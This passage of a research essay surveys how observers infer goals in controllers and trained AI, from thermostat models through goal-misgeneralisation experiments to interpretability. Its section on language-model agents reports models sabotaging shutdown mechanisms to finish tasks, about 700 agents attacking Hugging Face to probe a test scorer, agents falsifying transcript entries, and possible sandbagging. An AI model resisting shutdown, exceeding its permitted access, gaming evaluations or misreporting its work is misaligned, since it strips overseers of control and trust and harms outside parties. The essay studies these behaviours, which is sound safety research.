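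The definition is not entirely clear-cut. A slightly more elaborate thermostat could run the pump for a few minutes, check whether the reading rose, and reverse its commands if it fell. It would pass the test with the reversed pump, but it would still only be following a fixed rule, and it might fail if the pump responded a day late. The experimenter also has to judge how much time to give a system to learn before counting its failure against it, since a cyclist whose handlebars suddenly steer the opposite way will fall off at first.

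Kenton and colleagues describe cases where their algorithm fails. If a person and a robot share one objective, it classes them as a single agent. If the experimenter leaves the true objective out of the list of variables, it labels the causes of that objective as the objective. For instance, an experimenter who studied a designer and a thermostat together but left out the occupants' comfort might conclude that the designer wanted the room at a certain temperature for its own sake.

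### Predicting choices from a stated goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but measure something narrower. Their observer states a candidate goal as a utility function and finds out how well it predicts the system's choices. The prediction assumes noisy rationality, but multiplies each action's expected utility by a number β, which describes how reliably the system picks the better actions. For a single choice, the measure is

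goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

For a series of choices, the observer adds up the terms in the square brackets and counts later consequences in the expected utility.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, so the average logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's moves is −0.50. Guessing at random between two moves would give −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Random behaviour scores 0, as does any behaviour when the actions cannot affect the candidate goal. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β gives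 the same predictions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently bad results are no more likely to be an accident than consistently good ones. They mention that systems that do worse than chance could be given a negative score, but they leave this out for simplicity. A negative score would distinguish a working thermostat from one with a reversed heater. Suppose a thermostat can only switch its heater on or off, and the candidate goal is to have the room as close as possible to 20 °C at the next reading. If it always picks the better option, it scores 0.69 per decision. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat always picks the worse option and still scores 0.69, whereas with the sign included it would score −0.69.

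If the observer has no particular goal in mind, the measure can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. As the goal grew, the policy's score for that goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score from the search stayed high because the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like pursuit of those squares alone. An observer who relied on the search would have judged the agent strongly goal-directed but attributed too narrow a goal to it.

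The class of utility functions also needs limits. If it includes utilities for the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one of those utilities works like the thermostat's rule cost. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the grid. However, the observer has to choose those variables and can miss the one that matters.

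They also prove that if a decision is connected with a distant variable only through its effect on a nearer one, the nearer variable scores at least as high. In a model where the heater is connected with the water pipes only through the temperature of the room, room temperature will score at least as high as pipe temperature. The measure could therefore never show that somebody was heating the room purely to protect the pipes.

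To calculate the score, the observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a log of behaviour is not enough. The score also applies only to the conditions in which the system operated. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

### Ability and willingness

A mouse that scores 0.19 may have little interest in cheese or a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations for language models. They treat goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been set. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, outline the method: the researchers first estimate the model's abilities in controlled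 settings and then work out the best behaviour that those abilities would allow. In simplified form, the comparison is

share of ability used = result achieved / best result that the measured abilities allow

Two models with the same success rate can differ in how much of their ability they use. Suppose each completes 60% of a set of tasks, but tests of the separate skills involved imply that the first could complete 90% and the second only 60%. The first is then using two-thirds of its ability, and the second all of it.

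Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they evaluated were not fully goal-directed. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. Everitt and colleagues do not think a lack of full goal-directedness is necessarily a fault, because many ethical principles limit the means an agent may use to pursue its goal.

A shortfall might also occur because combining several skills in a long task is an ability of its own, which tests of the separate skills would not measure. Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", could also distort the result. Arghal and colleagues mention research on it, though they describe the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI as limited and often anecdotal. A model that held back only on the tests of separate skills would seem to have less ability, and therefore more willingness, than it had. Even a perfect score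 would not establish the model's own goal. Arghal and colleagues warn that as systems become more capable, success becomes a weaker sign of the intended objective, because a system with a different objective may find it useful to behave well.

It is also unclear what should count as an ability. On a freezing day the thermostat lets the room settle at 19 °C, although the heater could keep it at 20 °C by supplying 2 °C per hour. If the thermostat's ability includes the heater's full output, the thermostat is not fully using its ability. If only the circuit counts, the thermostat has only one way of behaving, so it does as well as it can at every possible goal.

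### Readings that fit everything

McGregor and colleagues ask which goals and beliefs an observer could attribute to a system without contradiction. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer imagines an environment that sometimes gives a success signal, which the system cannot see. If the system's behaviour makes at least one success as likely as possible in that environment, the observer may treat the environment as a description of what the system wants and believes. The imagined environment does not have to resemble the real one.

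They prove that every system has at least one such reading, although it may be trivial. For example, if success never happens in an environment, every behaviour is optimal because all do equally well. A stricter requirement, that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one, excludes such cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a companion paper with the full proofs, shows that all deterministic behaviours meet this requirement, and no others do. For any deterministic behaviour, the observer can imagine a world in which any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. Random behaviour cannot be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, each of which would do just as well.

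The second result has an exception for systems with limited abilities. In a simple version of a known puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off with probability ½ at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other strategy without memory does as well.

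These results allow an observer to keep attributing a goal to the thermostat despite the reversed-heater test. The thermostat responds to its sensor in the same way before and after the rewiring, so any interpretation that fitted before still fits. The observer can say that the thermostat still wants the room at 20 °C but falsely believes that the heater heats. People make similar mistakes, and when a driver presses the wrong pedal, nobody concludes that he has changed his destination. But if an observer can attribute any false belief, no behaviour can count as evidence against any goal.

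Biehl and Virgo add constraints based on the system's internal states. An observer must assign a belief to each state, and when a new input changes the state, the new belief must follow from the old one by Bayes' rule. The beliefs may be false as long as they are consistent. The system's actions must also be the best ones for its goal, given those beliefs. These requirements rule out some interpretations, but the observer has to know how the system works at the physical level, which Biehl and Virgo call a strong assumption.

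The companion paper expresses doubt that agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle by Orseau and colleagues' method. This seems too pessimistic. The theorem shows that having some goal-and-belief reading is no evidence of agency, but Orseau and colleagues compare explanations by how well they fit the record and how short they are. An explanation that imagines a world punishing every departure from the thermostat's rule has to include that rule, so it can hardly be shorter than the rule alone. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way of saying which readings are better, which was the main question for Dennett.

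### Dependence on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with cases in which pursuing a goal looks the same as behaving at random, using the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a wandering mouse is doing as well as possible. If a stone replaces the mouse, it cannot move, so staying still is optimal. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes.

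MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 for the maze without cheese, since the mouse's moves cannot affect whether it gets any. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available there, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is correct but not a serious problem, because the score measures evidence of a goal and behaviour in that maze provides none. They accept that giving 0 when behaviour cannot affect the outcome may already deal with the stone. They think the score for the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the problem, and they have a point. If only the final state counts, the mouse scores 0, but if the side from which it falls in also counts, a mouse that always turns left can get the maximum score. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could handle the stone and the black hole by allowing for limited abilities, but a stone that uses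 all the ability it has would presumably count as fully goal-directed.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or something to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. An observer who has found a goal with n conditions can always add another that the mouse's behaviour also satisfied, and the record doesn't show whether the extra condition is part of the goal. The nearest squares in MacDermott and colleagues' grid are a small example of this problem.

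They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. MacDermott and colleagues' method models a single decision-maker in an environment where nothing else reasons about it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that methods that include such mutual reasoning quickly become impractical to compute.

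Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the relation between a system and the model an observer uses for it, not a property of the system alone. A defender of such scores can accept this and reply that a relation can be measured exactly. A seated train passenger moves at 0 km/h relative to the carriage and perhaps 200 km/h relative to the ground, but this does not make speed a matter of opinion. Similarly, any two observers who agree on the candidate goal, the available actions and the environment will calculate the same score for the on-off thermostat. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as practical tools if users state their assumptions and keep to suitable cases.

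The reply holds for the score but not for the choice of candidate goal. On ordinary days, the on-off thermostat scores 0.69 per decision both for keeping the sensor close to 20 °C and for keeping the room close to 20 °C. These figures are exact, and they would diverge if a lamp beside the sensor made it warmer than the room.

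## Learned controllers whose candidate goals part in new conditions

Anyone who has read a thermostat's control law can predict what it will do when a lamp beside its sensor makes its candidate goals require different actions. A learned controller is harder to predict, because its designer chooses a reward but training produces the control law. Training may not distinguish between the candidate goals any better than an outside observer can.

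Suppose a designer trains a network to play a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The network gets 10 points for touching the coin. A reward of 10 points for reaching the end of the level would have been given at the same moments. The training algorithm uses the reward only as a series of numbers, so if the two rewards agree at every step of training and the random numbers are the same, it produces exactly the same network from either. If someone later moves the coin, the network's behaviour therefore can't depend on which reward the designer had in mind.

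The rewards don't have to match this closely. If two goals recommend the same actions in every training level, a policy that is perfect for one is perfect for the other, and more training in the same levels will not separate them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. One of its lemmas shows that training in an ambiguous environment can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, but finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

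### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained networks on arcade-style games with new levels generated by a program, so the networks had to learn general skills and could not memorise a route. They then changed one pattern that had held throughout training.

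| Task | What earned reward | Regularity in training | Change at test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze, first version | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second version | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | The only target was both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
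| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The 89% comes from 102 runs and leaves out those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In CoinRun, the failure rate needs a baseline because an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by chance. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agent that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline implied, which could mean that it had a slight interest in coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which its own standard agent also had a slight advantage. But it suggests that the agent may simply have been good at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

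Keys and chests differs from the other tasks because collecting keys is useful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains how the effect of valuing keys for their own sake depends on the numbers of keys and chests in a version of the game. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also values keys collects all 3 and then opens 3 chests, much as an agent that values only chests would. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, only 3 keys are useful, but the agent that also values keys makes long detours for the other 7. Langosco and colleagues' agent sometimes tried to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The language model that picked up useless keys in a text maze was a milder case.

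Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for failures in which an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to explain the term and distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user supplies a poor proxy for the intended goal. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. Those systems would have scored well on the reward they received, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on a reward that was correct.

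### A lost goal or a lost skill

An agent that misses the coin may have become incompetent in unfamiliar levels. To distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau's comparison of agent and device explanations. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions but its path is still more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

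They tried this in a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal. As before, lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Behaviour in the grid | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts from a new place | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
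| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second and third policies both fail, but only the second looks like an agent. So the method can sort clear cases that the researchers constructed for the purpose. They did not apply it to CoinRun, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. It might not give a clear answer for CoinRun anyway, because "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" is a short device rule that may predict the agent's path about as well as the goal of reaching the end.

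The criterion for CoinRun itself was simpler. Dying or getting stuck counted as a failure of capability, and reaching the end without the coin counted as goal misgeneralisation. This is reasonable for CoinRun, where survival takes skill. It would work less well for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reproduced the preference for the yellow gem in simplified 5 × 5 mazes. Even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects there before time ran out, so the study reports preference and capability together.

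Knowing that the agent has kept its skill doesn't tell us which goal it is pursuing. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always next to an end wall, so "go to the wall" is as consistent with training as "go right". Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

The same training also produced a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from the agent's current position and so guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would therefore have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

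### Replications and remedies

Rohin Shah, who proposed the term "goal misgeneralisation", and his colleagues replicated the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere in a test level. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. An agent that always ignored the coin would have lost at most 0.2 points out of an average of 10 in those conditions, so even a weak signal can matter over a long training run. The maze required more variation. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese appeared across quite a large region around the upper right corner.

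*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes training an agent to minimise its worst shortfall on any level instead of its average shortfall. If an agent ignores the coin, its worst shortfall is the full 10 points, however rare the levels that reveal this are. This should give rare levels more weight, but the training still has to include some levels where the goals require different actions.

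*CoinRun* instead describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there, and reports that it generalised to the correct goal. An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin is no longer always at the end of the level, but not which of the two the designer wanted it to reach. That preference has to come from somewhere else, such as the design of the algorithm.

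All these remedies also depend on someone, or some procedure, varying the right feature. In the second maze, the yellow line was already in a random place in every training level. This prevented the agent from learning to go to a fixed location, but did not separate the goal of reaching something yellow from the goal of reaching a line.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether such choices follow a pattern. They trained 108 agents in mazes, each to reach an object of one colour and shape, and trained most of them again on a second object. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects, often new ones, and recorded which it reached first. They did 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs.

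They summarised each agent's preferences by giving every object a score and assuming noisy rationality. If A scores one point higher than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores one point higher than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. The training had not required this consistency, since no agent had been trained to choose between two rewarded objects.

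The preferences also depended on the agents' training histories. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal did not share those features. When the two goals did share a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences significantly. Brown and Young modelled this process by representing an agent with a few variables that change during training. Their model predicted the preferences well from the training history alone, and it also worked for types of history they had not used to fit it.

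This is encouraging, but it comes from toy mazes, and the details do not transfer easily. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes tended to follow shape more than colour, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze followed colour. Someone who used either study to predict which feature the agents would follow in the other would have been wrong.

### What an ideal observer could predict

Brown and Young's observer knows how the agent was trained. Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who has only behavioural data but can make three strong assumptions about the agent. The first is that the agent behaves as if it had a world model, a set of causal rules that give each variable's value from its causes and from unmeasured factors. The second, optimality, is that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The third, which they call grounding,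 is that the model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision in the training environment. The observer has unlimited data on the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A variable Z records which of two levels, also coded 0 and 1, a patient's blood pressure is at. Patients are of five equally common types, but neither the AI nor the observer can see which type a patient is. The question is which treatment the AI would choose for patients who also take a second drug that sets Z to 1.

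The table shows two world models the AI might have. Each entry gives the outcome of treatment 0 and then of treatment 1.

| Patient type | Z in training | Does well in training, both models | Does well with second drug, model A | Does well with second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
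| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| All patients | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

The models agree about everything that happens in training, so no amount of training data could distinguish them. With the second drug, an AI with model A would choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. Both AIs have the same goal, which is for as many patients as possible to do well. They differ only in their predictions for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the second drug changes.

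To see how much an observer can say, divide the patients by their blood pressure in training. For the 40% who already had Z = 1, the second drug changes nothing. Treatment 1 works for all of them, which is 40% of all patients, and treatment 0 works for half, which is 20%. The training data don't constrain what the AI expects for the other 60%. In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI expects it to fail for all of them and treatment 0 to succeed for all of them. The expected advantage of treatment 1 is then

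0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

In the worst case for treatment 0, its advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Bellot and colleagues give these two bounds, which together mean that the AI may expect treatment 1 to do anything from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0. The observer therefore can't rule out either choice. Model B reaches the lower bound exactly.

The range would be narrower if more patients had Z = 1 in training. If these patients made up more than two-thirds of the total, and treatment 1 still worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, the observer could rule out treatment 0. Behaviour from additional environments in which the AI is also grounded can narrow the range too, as can a causal assumption, such as that a measured variable accounts for everything that influences both blood pressure and the outcome.

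Weaker assumptions make the range wider, as Bellot and colleagues' variations on the example show:

| What the observer assumes | Least advantage of treatment 1 | Least advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, known effect of the second drug | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Training probabilities only approximately right | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
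| New population with Z = 1 in 90% of patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Some unspecified change affecting blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

An advantage cannot be lower than −1, so in the last row the observer has learned nothing from the behaviour. That row is perhaps the most realistic, because people who deploy a system rarely know exactly how its new surroundings will differ.

The theorem limits forecasts, but an experiment could still show which treatment the AI prefers. If the AI acts optimally, a single case with the second drug would be enough. However, a patient would already have received the treatment by then. Simulating the case avoids this, but only helps if the AI responds as it would to a real case.

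### Motives of language-model agents

Language models that act as agents receive their tasks in words, so a researcher can change the conditions by rewriting a few sentences. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, describes more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. This behaviour could reflect a goal of survival, or a goal of finishing the task, with the shutdown treated as an obstacle.

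In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate these explanations in a similar setting. A model worked through a series of maths problems and, partway through, learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The team ran about 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
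| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with a notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No precedence rule, but shutdown comes after the task is complete | 100% |

The team counted the model as non-compliant unless it immediately requested the next problem, even if it only looked around briefly first, so the true rate of resistance was below the reported 7%. The later rows are more informative, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it faced replacement and kept resisting after it had finished the maths. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 episodes each.

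In the last version, the model had no work left to finish, so avoiding shutdown was no longer useful, and the model stopped avoiding it. This is good evidence that the goal of finishing the task explains most of the resistance in this setting. As the team acknowledged, the model could still have a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. The model also often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the threat was real.

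The results depend heavily on wording. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and they worked less well than the team's instructions in the team's own setting. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* adds that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some critics think the contrast between the two motives matters less than it seems. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that is still running, so a model that cares only about its task has a reason to avoid shutdown unless it has been clearly told to allow it. They are right that this makes the behaviour worrying, but the two motives still lead to different predictions for a model that has finished its work, and the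 experiment tested those predictions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to infer the agents' motive after the event. The agents might have been looking for the answers to their test problems, or for information about how the automatic scorer worked. METR judged that finding information about the scorer was the primary motive.

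Its main evidence is that the answers would have been of little use to the agents. They already had a way to produce the answers, and many were confident that their problems had no legitimate solution. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got an answer and to reject one obtained improperly. An agent with these beliefs gains more from learning about the scorer than from another copy of the answers.

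As far as METR could establish, the scorer made no such check. An observer who knew how the scoring worked, and assumed that the agents knew too, would have expected them to submit the answers they had and stop. Their behaviour fits the goal of a passing score only if they also held a false belief about the scoring. METR could identify that belief because the agents had written it down, whereas the medical AI in Bellot and colleagues' example leaves no such notes.

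The goal of passing the test does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the group, and METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. But many of the volunteers had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they may not have sacrificed much. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could also explain why they took on work that other agents assigned. METR did not investigate this, because the causes in training were outside the agreed scope.

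The evidence has weaknesses. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and used AI agents for much of the reading, though it describes them as often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small tests.

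METR also had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so it could not rerun the test with different instructions, as Google DeepMind's team had done with the shutdown. With access, it could have truthfully told new agents that only the answer counted and checked whether they still paid attention to the scorer.

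## Evidence from inside the controller

METR relied on the agents' written notes, which recorded part of the process that produced their behaviour. A researcher who can examine the inside of a controller may learn much more. Demski's remark that a control system is all anthropomorphism implies that an observer's only evidence is how the system steers. This is doubtful when the observer can remove a thermostat's cover or inspect a network's weights.

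### Optimisers defined by structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the essay Demski was replying to, defines an optimiser by its internal structure, regardless of what it achieves. The system must run an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap is therefore not an optimiser because it runs no such search, although the person who designed it was one.

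The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a blog post that credits Demski with it. Filan was criticising definitions under which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity would be much lower if the system were absent or acted randomly. A bottle cap would count as optimising the amount of water kept in the bottle, because the water would escape without it. Filan thought his own liver was a better counterexample, since a cap is easy to describe as a rigid object and a liver has no such simple description. He would earn no money without a working liver, and it is hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would raise his bank balance much further. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

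In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan pointed out that the definition also wrongly excludes some optimisers. A similar example is a house with a second, identical thermostat and heater that start only if the first ones fail. Removing the first thermostat would not change the house's temperature, so by this definition that thermostat achieves nothing, even though it alone controls the temperature.

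Filan wanted a definition that someone could check from a program's source code without running the program. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one. One reader defended a behavioural criterion by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle in a much wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including hostile ones. This criterion is close to Flint's test of a broad basin. It distinguishes the two caps, but it gives no reason why the liver's goal should be digestion and not money.

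Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two objectives that an observer might attribute to a trained network. The behavioural objective is the one its behaviour appears to optimise, which they define as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. They accept that even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, such as a reward of 1 for doing whatever the brick does, but they consider it uninformative. The mesa-objective is the one the network actually uses when it searches, so only a system that searches has one.

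Two thermostats illustrate this distinction. The first has a gain of 1.9 built into its circuit. The second stores the comfort cost, including the weight of 3.99 on temperature deviations, and an estimate of how fast the house loses heat. Every morning it calculates the total comfort cost for each gain from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1 and adopts the gain with the lowest total, which is 1.9. If nobody updates the heat-loss estimate, the two thermostats behave identically in every house and in all weather, so they have the same behavioural objective and no experiment on their behaviour could distinguish them. By the structural definition, however, only the second is an optimiser, with the comfort cost as its objective.

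An engineer who opened the second thermostat could change its stored weight from 3.99 to 9.6, and its gain would be 3 the next morning. The first thermostat contains no such weight. The engineer could also look up whether the second thermostat was using the comfort cost or the rule cost, which no one could determine from records of the original room.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect the mesa-objective to be a better guide to behaviour in new conditions, because the system uses it to compute its behaviour. The second thermostat shows that this is only partly right. In the leaky house, a gain of 1.56 would minimise the comfort cost, but the thermostat still uses 1.9 because its estimate of heat loss is out of date. To predict its behaviour, an observer would need to know the estimate as well as the objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search is enough to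 produce a coherent objective, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### The thermostat's dial

An ordinary thermostat has no stored cost, but it does have a dial, and the dial is set to 20 °C while the room averages 19 °C. With R for the dial setting, the earlier formula for the room's settled temperature becomes

T = 0.95R + T_out/20

Turning the dial up by 1 °C therefore raises the room temperature by 0.95 °C, whatever the weather. One might call 20 °C the goal because the dial is the part that represents the target, or because turning the dial changes the temperature the thermostat steers the room towards.

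If the wire behind the dial came loose, the dial would still point to 20 but turning it would do nothing, and nobody would still call that setting the thermostat's goal. The circuit that computes 38 − 1.9T contains no 20, but raising the 38 by 1.9 has the same effect as turning a dial up by a degree. Both cases suggest that the effect of changing a value is what matters.

An effect on the room's temperature is not enough to identify the goal, though, because changing the gain also affects the temperature. The table compares turning the dial up by a degree with raising the gain from 1.9 to 3.9.

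| Outdoors | Dial 20, gain 1.9 | Dial 21, gain 1.9 | Dial 20, gain 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 18.5 °C | 19.45 °C | 19.25 °C |
| 0 °C | 19 °C | 19.95 °C | 19.5 °C |
| 10 °C | 19.5 °C | 20.45 °C | 19.75 °C |

Turning up the dial raises the whole range but leaves it 1 °C wide. Raising the gain halves the width of the range because the thermostat opposes the weather more strongly. This is a good reason to call the dial adjustment a change of target and the gain adjustment a change of effort.

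The sensor is harder to distinguish from the dial. The heater responds only to the difference between the dial setting and the sensor reading, so raising the dial by a degree and cooling the sensor by a degree have the same effect on the heater. To tell them apart, one has to look at what changes each one. The sensor reading changes with the room's temperature, while the dial setting changes only when somebody turns it.

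Opening this thermostat's case mainly saves an experiment. An observer could instead warm the room with a separate heater and see that the thermostat's own heater switches off at 20 °C. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for most trained networks, and their parts have no labels.

### Cheese in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues made an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained policy, and believed they were the first to succeed. They used one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had learned to reach cheese placed in the top right 5 × 5 squares of each maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

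Mini and colleagues first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, looking at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including how far the cheese was from the dividing square, was right 82.4% of the time. They concluded that the network pursued different goals in different mazes, and that being close to the cheese made it more likely to head there.

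They then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a picture of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. They inspected these by eye and picked out 11 whose positive values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

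Setting a single activation to a large positive value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured success by the typical probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target.

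Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but they resemble the thermostat's sensor more than its dial. Their values follow the cheese around the maze, and editing them makes the network behave as if the cheese had moved, much as showing it a false picture would. An edit that worked like a dial would change what the network seeks without changing its information about the maze. The study found circuits for only one of the network's goals, the cheese, and did not explain why the network is also drawn to the corner.

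### Plans in Sokoban

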